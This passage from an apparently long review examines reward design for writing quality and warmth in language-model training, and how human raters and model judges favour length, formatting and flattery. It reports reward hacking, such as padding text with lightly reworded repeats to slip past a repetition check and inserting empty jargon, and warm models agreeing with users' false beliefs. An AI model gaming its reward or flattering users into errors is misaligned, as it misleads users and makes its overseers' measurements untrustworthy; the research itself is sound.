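| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 8.55 | 1343 |

With the same three rewards, the model did worse than the supervised one when it wrote without planning, but beat R1 when it planned and had been trained on more books. The rewards therefore only partly explain its performance. Planning nearly doubled the Arena-Write rating but added only 1% on WritingBench. LongWriter-Zero also trailed R1 on some of what it was trained for, scoring 8.5 to R1's 8.7 for meeting length requirements and 8.4 to R1's 8.6 in literature and art.

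The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement. Arena-Write used Qwen2.5-72B, the same model from which Wu and colleagues had built their writing reward. If training taught the policy to produce whatever that model scores highly, its Arena-Write results would improve whether or not the writing did. WritingBench used a smaller Qwen model, trained on human scores, that agrees with people 83% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, because this judge is small, a policy may be able to trick it with particular words or sentences.

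They therefore added two further checks on about 200 real requests. GPT-4.1, from a different developer, gave LongWriter-Zero a win rate above 62% against each of six leading models. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees then compared its texts with those of R1 and Qwen3-235B. The annotators declared more ties than GPT-4.1 had, but still preferred LongWriter-Zero overall. The human result is better evidence than the Arena-Write rating, but it can't show how much the rewards contributed, because the comparison didn't include a version of the model trained without them.

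### Rubrics and vetoes

Because a rubric reward is usually a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts, a text can fail the most important criterion and still get a moderate score. The first section's rubric for replies to customers gave 3 points for answering the question, 1 for plain words and −2 for flattery. A plainly worded reply that neither flatters nor answers the question scores 3/6, or 0.5. A developer can prevent this by making a criterion a *veto*, so that failing it sets the reward to zero. With a veto on answering the question, this reply would score zero. A second veto on flattery would reduce a flattering but useful reply from 0.67 to zero.

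A judge's mistakes do more harm when the judge can veto a rollout. Suppose all sixteen rollouts in a group are equally good, but the judge wrongly vetoes one. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about −3.9, the lowest possible with sixteen rollouts. Vetoes are therefore better suited to criteria that a judge can assess reliably, such as whether a reply contains the requested letter, than to criteria such as elegance.

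### Comparing an answer with a reference

Even with a rubric, a judge may find it easier to decide which of two stories is better than to say whether one deserves 7 or 8 out of 10. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a *pairwise* reward, based on such comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for each writing task, with some criteria specific to the request and others about general quality. DeepSeek-V3.1 then used the rubric to compare the policy's text with a high-quality reference. The policy earned 1 if its text was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse.

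They compared this with having the judge score each text alone, and trained Qwen3-8B both ways. The figures are WritingBench scores out of 100, and the model scored 71.8 before this training.

| Reward | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each text alone | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Comparison with a reference | 77.9 | 78.4 |

Comparing rollouts with a reference worked better than scoring them individually, with both PPO and GRPO. (*R2-Write* also claims that PPO consistently beats GRPO, but PPO did worse with individual scores.) But the comparison reward has only three values, so, like a threshold, it gives the policy nothing to learn from when every rollout loses to the reference.

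Liu and colleagues also wanted the model to revise its drafts. Reasoning had helped much less with writing than with mathematics. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised the score on AIME 2025 from 24.6 to 73.9, but on WritingBench only from 78.2 to 79.1. They found that models planned their texts but rarely checked or revised them. They therefore had one model draft a text, a judge criticise it, and the first model rewrite the criticism as its own second thoughts before revising. They kept only revisions that raised the judge's score, and trained the policy to imitate 3,000 of these examples.

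Reinforcement learning then rewarded both the answer and the reflections that led to it. A reflection earns 1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a change that fits the rubric, and the final text makes that change. Otherwise it earns −1. The process reward $R_p$ is the average over all reflections, and it counts only if the answer reward $R_a$ is above zero:

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

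This is a conditioned reward, like the length rewards that count only for correct answers. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it gives these totals:

| Answer compared with the reference | All reflections useful | Half useful | None useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Worse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the purpose of the condition, which is to stop the policy from earning anything for impressive self-criticism that ends in a poor text. But the last column shows a flaw. If its reflections were useless, a text as good as the reference earns less than a worse one, because only the better text is penalized for them. This happens whenever $\alpha$ is below two-thirds. Scoring reflections from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 would avoid it.

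| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers only | 78.4 |
| Imitating the revision examples | 80.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on answers | 82.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on answers and reflections | 83.8 |

Imitation accounted for about nine of the twelve points gained. The process reward added 1.6 points and made the reasoning about 20% shorter. But the score on AIME 2025 fell slightly, from 67.8 after imitation to 64.8 after reinforcement learning.

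Language models judged these results, although Liu and colleagues checked the rubrics against human judgments. Some of their evidence is also circular, because they measured the quality of reflections with the same three criteria that the process reward uses. They report that this quality rose from 0.66 to 0.81 with the reward.

The same benchmark can also rank models differently when different researchers run it. Wu and colleagues found that LongWriter-Zero outscored R1 on WritingBench, but in later tests by Liu and colleagues, LongWriter-Zero scored 76.6 and a newer version of R1 scored 79.0. The newer R1 may be better, but LongWriter-Zero also scored about ten points lower than in the earlier tests, after adjusting for their different scales. Differences of one or two points between papers therefore mean little.

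### Feedback on stories

Human readers had a larger part in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to give authors feedback on their stories. They wanted feedback that identifies the story's biggest problem (priority), applies only to that story (specificity), and would improve the story if the author followed it (actionability).

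They trained a small reward model for each quality on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated. The models' predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority, where 1 is perfect. The main reward was the average of the three predicted ratings. Other versions used only one of them or left one out.

The reward rose in every case, but the feedback did not always become more constructive, as judged by a panel of three language models. With the simpler of two prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's average reward score on short stories rose from 0.88 to 0.97, but its average rank among the fourteen systems worsened from 6.54 to 6.76. The rank worsened more on two sets of longer stories.

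Stahl and colleagues then hired five native English speakers with experience in writing or editing. Each rated the same 600 pieces of feedback on a scale from 1 to 5. All the trained models in this test started from Gemma-2-9B.

| Model | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
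| Gemma, actionability reward only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

These ratings are the strongest evidence in this area that rewarding writing quality can produce text that readers value. The reward models were trained on other people's judgments, and the raters compared versions of the same model with and without training. The raters agreed only modestly (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the overall improvement was statistically significant for both trained versions.

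Stahl and colleagues recommend combining all three rewards as a balanced choice, but rewarding actionability alone did best in their human ratings, even on the qualities it left out. The priority scores may explain why. On short stories, training with all three rewards raised the priority reward model's score from 0.67 to 0.93, while the human rating for priority across all the stories only went from 4.23 to 4.24. The model had apparently learned to score well with that reward model without getting better at finding the biggest problem. Priority was also the quality that the reward models predicted least well, so dropping it may have removed more noise than information.

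They also warn that the reward models reflect a consensus of particular annotators, so an author with an unusual style might receive feedback that pushes the story towards what those annotators considered good writing. The reward does not measure whether the feedback is accurate, although only 2.8% of the ratings for their full method were the lowest possible.

### Exploits and fixes

While DeepSeek was training R1, a learned helpfulness reward kept rising but the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined. DeepSeek therefore used the reward only briefly, near the end of training. Over R1's whole final stage, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%, and the Codeforces rating rose too. The Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was not the model that had supplied the reward. But DeepSeek had collected the verdicts for its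 reward model using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, which may have favoured R1 on that test.

Wu and colleagues found three exploits in LongWriter-Zero:

- Stories occasionally opened with stock phrases such as "Early morning", because the writing reward model reliably scored them well.
- When a text was too short, the model padded it with passages it had already written, changing a few words so that the repetition check missed them.
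- The model inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that added nothing to the meaning, because the reward model had a mild bias towards them.

They responded with stricter checks on structure and a multi-stage detector for repeated wording and patterns. These measures greatly reduced the most common exploits but did not eliminate them. They also mainly target padding. A stock opening appears only once in each story, so a detector that reads one story at a time would miss it. Wu and colleagues suggest that people regularly read samples during training, which would help them notice an opening that recurs across stories.

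*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of padding that is easier to count. Its model lists the emotions a speaker shows in a video. The reward compares this list with the correct one, using charts that group related emotion words. Synonyms don't affect the score, but each additional emotion is another chance of a match, so the model began to produce long lists.

The researchers tried three penalties for lists longer than the correct one. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. The factors are as follows, where $m$ is the number of words in the correct list and $n$ is the number in the model's list.

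| Penalty | Factor for 6 words when 3 are correct | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| $\log m / \log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.25 | 67.44 |

All three versions of the penalty stopped the long lists, and even the strictest lowered the benchmark score by less than one point. Lian and colleagues recommend the other two, because the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The benchmark used the same scoring method as the reward but without the penalty, so the model with the exploit scored highest and the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

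Because log 1 is zero, the logarithmic penalty removes the whole reward when the correct list has one word and the model gives two, even if one of the two is right. This makes it the harshest penalty for clips with a single correct emotion, although the researchers describe it as the most lenient.

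## Experiments on warmth and its cost in accuracy

Padding and stock phrases seldom mislead readers, but a warm tone could, because a friendly reply may leave out a correction that the user needs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the study shows what side effects a warm style can have but doesn't test a reward for warmth.

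### How the researchers made models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They sorted these by type of request, such as factual questions, advice and code, and sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every answer in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. Finally, they trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

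The researchers measured warmth with a metric called SocioT. It compares the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to a text after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after phrases such as "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the study compares each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Their ratings matter because later researchers found that SocioT gave the more empathetic of two answers the higher score only 31% of the time, less often than chance. The metric seems to track closeness and informality more than empathy.

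### How many more errors the warm models made

The test questions came from four sets with checkable answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and a set of 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the free-text answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human ones. They also repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, or both.

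| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As written | 7.43 |
| With an emotion | 8.87 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| With a false belief | 11 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which seems inconsistent with the average rise of 7.43. The averages for the four question sets are also below 10, at 8.6 for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for general knowledge. Averages exceed 10 only when the user is sad or states a false belief, and the upper end of the range presumably comes from particular models in unfavourable conditions. For an ordinary question, 7.43 is the better summary. That is still a large effect, because the original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the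 task. The average relative increase in the error rate was 60%.

Warm models already made about seven points more errors when the user stated no belief, so only about four of the 11 points for false beliefs can be attributed to sycophancy. In one of the study's illustrations, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a vaguer failure. When asked whether coughing stops a heart attack, a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" and said it could sometimes bring relief.

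### The study's controls

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth caused the drop in accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on primary-school mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the accuracy gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

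In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the accuracy losses in the three larger models. But a cold rewrite also removes distractions, so it is not a neutral baseline. The two smaller models had no such control.

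Finally, instead of fine-tuning the models, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the text given to a model before a conversation to guide its behavior. Accuracy again fell, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When the question included a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B.

### The reply: training data as the culprit

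In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in October that the study lacked the right control, a model trained on the same conversations without rewritten answers. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept the original answers, one used the warm rewriting, and one adapted the tone to the request, such as direct for mathematics and warm for personal troubles. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

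They also built warm and adaptive versions of a smaller dataset, with 4,803 examples whose subjects match the tests more closely. The table averages their published scores over the three models. "Facts" is the mean score on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. "Honesty" comes from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure. "Empathy" is a judge's score from 1 to 5 for replies to mental-health questions in CounselBench.

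| Training | Facts | Honesty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 50% | 3.66 |
| ChatGPT conversations, original answers | 59.3% | 46% | 3.16 |
| ChatGPT conversations, warm | 59.8% | 55% | 4.26 |
| ChatGPT conversations, adaptive | 59.9% | 70% | 3.28 |
| Matched subjects, warm | 65.1% | 35% | 3.60 |
| Matched subjects, adaptive | 63.8% | 52% | 3.61 |

The first column supports the reply. Training on the original answers lowered the score by about six points, and making the answers warm lowered it no further. With matched subjects, the warm models lost less than one point. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the drop came from a shift in the training data, since long chats with ChatGPT differ greatly from short factual questions. But the matched dataset was less than a third of the size and had no version without a tone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from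 the choice of subjects.

The honesty results support the paper's title less well. On matched subjects, the warm models scored 17 points lower on honesty than the adaptive ones, and lower in all three cases. Both versions used the same questions, so tone is the most likely cause. However, the ChatGPT conversations show no such drop compared with the original answers, and MASK has only 125 questions.

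Other differences between the two studies make a direct comparison risky. Shi and colleagues used smaller models, far more conversations and a higher learning rate, which could all increase any damage from fine-tuning itself. Their TruthfulQA and MedQA questions were multiple-choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text and found almost no loss on a multiple-choice test. Their sycophancy test asks for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, which seldom involve a false belief to correct. So the reply explains much of the loss on plain questions in small models, but leaves the larger gap for sad or mistaken users mostly untested.

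### What prompts alone can do

Shi and colleagues also compared eight system prompts without training anything. This removes the shift in training data altogether. Here are four of the prompts, with facts and empathy calculated as before:

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: facts | Empathy | Llama-3.1-8B: facts | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 76.9% | 3.67 | 65.2% | 3.47 |
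| Extreme empathy | 75.8% | 4.73 | 63.2% | 4.69 |
| Close friend, from the *Nature* study | 72.0% | 4.34 | 56.6% | 4.67 |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 78.3% | 3.79 | 68.8% | 3.78 |

Llama's accuracy fell by almost nine points with the close-friend prompt, and no change in training data can explain the drop. The extreme-empathy prompt made Llama just as empathetic, but accuracy fell by only two points. The loss therefore depends heavily on how a developer asks for warmth. The close-friend prompt also asks for a casual style and conversational asides, which may cause some of the loss. Part of GPT-4o-mini's measured loss may be a scoring error, because the TriviaQA scorer accepts only exact matches and can mark a chatty but correct answer wrong.

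The last row is encouraging because telling the models to put accuracy first improved both scores, though empathy rose only slightly. No prompt in the comparison had both the highest empathy score and the best factual score.

### Turning a simulated user's feelings into a reward

A simulated user can score warmth for reinforcement learning. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate people, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the policy, the simulator reasons about how that person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

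Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. Some versions had to write out their thinking before each reply.

| Training | Emotional support | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
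| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 is partly circular, because the benchmark scores conversations with the same kind of simulated user that supplied the reward. When Wang and colleagues made the simulated users more reserved and demanding, the best model's score fell to 59.6. The training barely changed other abilities, which the researchers present as a sign that it is safe for general use. But in the *Nature* study, warm fine-tuning increased factual errors even though it left mathematics largely intact. *RLVER* reports no test of factual recall or of false beliefs, so its results can't rule out the same problem.

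Rewarding a model for a simulated user's emotion score could teach it to agree with false beliefs. Suppose a user has stopped taking a medicine because of a rumour. Two of four rollouts agree with the user and end with an emotion score of 80, while two correct the rumour and end at 60. GRPO gives the agreeable conversations an advantage of +1 and the honest ones −1. A simulated user whose hidden intention is to learn the truth might reverse the scores, so the outcome depends on how the developer writes the characters. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable", but no step checks the replies for factual accuracy the way a mathematics reward checks an answer. They also found that praise became much more frequent during training. They interpret this as growing empathy, but a model learning to flatter would produce the same trend.

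Later methods assign the reward to individual turns. *EIBench* (2026) tracks how upset the simulated user is and how willing they are to engage, and rewards each reply that improves either. *MICA* (2026) represents the user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, where the origin means that every need is met. It rewards each reply by how much it reduces the user's distance from the origin. A reply that reduces the distance from 5 to 3 earns 2, and one that leaves it at 1 earns nothing. A reward based on the distance alone would favour the second reply. Rewarding the change in distance identifies more precisely which reply comforted the user, but a false reassurance that reduces the distance by the same amount earns the same reward.

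### Empathy rewards and factual recall

Shi and colleagues measured factual recall after reinforcement learning. They took their reward from *PERM* (2026), which reports that over 70% of participants in a user study preferred its model. A judge, similar to the rubric judges used for writing quality, scores three things: whether the policy understood the user's feelings, whether it expressed itself warmly, and whether the reply met the user's unspoken need. The main term of the reward is the harmonic mean of these scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.42. A smaller term rewards clarity, objectivity and accuracy, though the judge assesses accuracy without a reference answer. The reward also penalizes excessive length.

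They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (CounselBench, 1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 35% | 29% |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
| Answers that don't follow the user's opinion | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 61% | 63% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 87% | 87% |

This is the most direct evidence on how an empathy reward affects accuracy, but it is limited. Recall fell by 30 questions out of 500, and honesty by about eight out of 125. Shi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covers one model and one run. They also didn't train a comparison model with the same algorithm and a neutral reward, which is the kind of control they had asked of the *Nature* study. Still, as after warm fine-tuning, factual recall got worse and mathematics was unharmed.

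### Why warmth might cost accuracy

One explanation is *correlation in the training data*. People often soften or omit unwelcome facts to be kind, so a model trained on their writing may become more agreeable whenever training makes it warmer. If so, better examples should help. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote the user's side of the same ChatGPT conversations to be more confrontational and paired it with warm, calming answers. The resulting models were warmer than the originals and harder to trick into harmful answers, whereas ordinary warm rewriting had made some models easier to trick. The experiment tested safety rather than factual accuracy, but it shows that the side effects of warmth depend on the training examples.

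Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that false agreement and praise correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activations. The researchers could strengthen or weaken either one without affecting the other. Praise is only part of warmth, but a model can evidently be nice to someone without agreeing with them.

Another possibility is that comfort and correction really do conflict. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering and found the critical ones the least warm. If that is how people perceive warmth, a reward based on their warmth ratings will discourage criticism however carefully the developer chooses the examples. The conflict has limits, because excessive validation also made the AI seem less competent and less trustworthy.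 *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) likewise finds only a moderate correlation (0.32) between how sycophantic and how empathetic a chatbot seems.

A conflict of this kind should appear only where the truth is unwelcome. It can explain why the gap widened when users stated a false belief, but it hardly explains why warm models did worse on general-knowledge questions, where no answer is unwelcome. *Side effects of narrow training* are a more plausible explanation for those errors, and the losses after training on unrewritten answers support it. But they can't fully explain the errors either, because warm prompts lowered accuracy without any training and cold fine-tuning mostly didn't lower it.

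The evidence is consistent with general damage from fine-tuning causing much of the accuracy loss on plain questions in small models, and warmth itself adding to the loss when a user is sad or mistaken. It doesn't show whether warmth has this effect because of a correlation in the training data or because warmth and accuracy really conflict. A developer can fix a bad correlation with better examples, but a real conflict requires deciding which quality comes first. OpenAI had to make such a decision when it withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

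An experiment could separate the explanations by training three copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps. One copy would imitate neutral answers, another the usual warm answers, and the third warm answers that always correct the user's mistakes. Researchers would then ask each copy the same free-text questions, including some that express a false belief and some where the truth is unwelcome, and have people rate the replies for warmth.

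| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Side effects of narrow training | The neutral copy loses as much accuracy as the warm ones |
| Correlation in the training data | The copy that corrects mistakes stays accurate, and people find it as warm as the other warm copy |
| Real conflict | The copy that corrects mistakes stays accurate, but people find it less warm when the truth is unwelcome |

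To learn how rewarding warmth affects accuracy, the researchers would need to repeat this experiment with reinforcement learning. One policy would receive a reward for warmth, another would receive it only when the answer was also correct, and a control would receive an equally strong reward for an unrelated style such as formality. If the second policy became as warm as the first without losing accuracy, rewarding warmth only in correct answers would be enough to avoid the trade-off.

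## Studies of what human raters and automated judges reward

The results of an experiment on warmth or style are only as reliable as the people or models that score the outputs. These raters also reward length, formatting and flattery, which a policy can produce more easily than good writing.

### How much of the gain is length

Answers tend to grow longer when developers train a model on human preferences. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the improvement came from that growth. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations, with machine-made labels). They then repeated the training with a reward that ignored everything except length:

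$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is the target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and one of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of content. Language models imitating human raters then compared each model's answers to 500 prompts with the answers that model gave before PPO.

| Training | WebGPT: wins | Tokens | Stack: wins | Tokens | RLCD: wins | Tokens |
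|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 50% | 203 | 50% | 59 |
| Learned reward model | 58% | 230 | 58% | 257 | 63% | 94 |
| Length only | 56% | 118 | 59% | 252 | 64% | 98 |
| Length only, no KL penalty | 53% | 167 | 58% | 248 | 51% | 163 |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 141 | 57% | 249 | 52% | 117 |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one, but the last row suggests that the simulated raters didn't just like long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers sampled without reinforcement learning was longer than the length-trained model's answer and still lost slightly more often than it won. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with description.

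They also sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rise within bands made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure was higher partly because those answers were already close to the length limit.

The reward models had learned from their data to favor longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so this reward model seems to have learned little besides a preference for length.

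The training method also affects length bias. Some simpler alternatives to PPO convert rewards into pairs of better and worse answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that this conversion produced more length bias than training directly on the same robust rewards. SimPO, which divides by length to counter the bias, produced shorter answers, but its policy was still strongly length-biased.

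### Subtracting the effect of length

A common remedy is to estimate how much reward an answer of a given length usually gets and subtract that amount. Suppose a reward model scores four answers, and the line that best fits their scores against their lengths rises by 1 point for every 100 words.

| Answer | Words | Reward | Expected from length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
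| B | 200 | 1.7 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| C | 300 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| D | 400 | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 |

D has the highest reward before the correction. C has the highest reward afterwards because its score is higher than expected for its length. The 100-word answer moves from last place to second.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use a flexible curve instead of a straight line, fitting it mostly to answers of similar length. Across 33 reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed deduction per character only reduced it to 0.21, because the same deduction made some reward models favour short answers. Combining the curve with the fixed deduction raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points. The curve alone made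 five of the 33 models worse, by about a point at most.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose pairs of better and worse answers, and trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the pairs. The models' length-adjusted win rates were roughly 9.5 and 7 points higher than with training on uncorrected scores. This measure may favor their method, which also adjusts for length.

The correction assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, it also removes reward they deserve. Suppose that, of the 1 point each extra 100 words adds in the example, 0.6 comes from useful content and 0.4 from bias. The correction still deducts the full point, so the 400-word answer loses 3 points relative to the 100-word answer, of which 1.8 were deserved. The rewards and lengths alone are not enough to separate the effect of useful content from that of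 bias.

Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects judges' verdicts through the amount of information in a response. Hu et al. prefer to compare answers with references of similar length. This avoids having to estimate how much to deduct for length, but it doesn't show whether the extra information was worth reading.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar regression to a popular chatbot benchmark to estimate how a model would score if its answers were as long as a baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this estimate needs enough answers of comparable length, which the benchmark doesn't check for. The paper gives an example in which a model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average and its corrected score seemed too high compared with its result on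 another test.

### Formatting, enthusiasm and flattery

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two answers to their own prompts. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the regression that turns these votes into ratings. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They warn that longer answers may also be better, as when a model explains its reasoning.

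In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone, with a language model classifying the tone of each chatbot's answers.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Length matters far more than anything else in the table, and emojis hardly matter. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this comparison doesn't control for length, and the very positive answers may also be longer. Contrary to this pattern, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

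Votes like these can't isolate the effect of a single feature, because an answer with more headers usually differs in other ways too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

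The automated scorers disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time, and least often on lists, about 15% of the time. Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people usually preferred it too.

People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. The reward models chose it about as often as people did but disagreed with them on many individual pairs. Two scorers that each favour flattery half the time could disagree on every pair, so similar overall rates don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs.

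The data these reward models learned from had milder imbalances. When only one answer had jargon, raters had picked it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature always lost, which reduced disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. It may not take much data to create such a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to inject a significant preference for a format.

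### Agreement between judges and people

Style can also outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring each quality separately made the language models better at noticing factual errors but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

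Good judges agree quite closely when a rubric narrows the question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the rubric formula in the first section, compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge graded answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The "wrongly credited" column gives the share of medical verdicts in which the judge's verdict was yes and the panel's was no.

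| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% |
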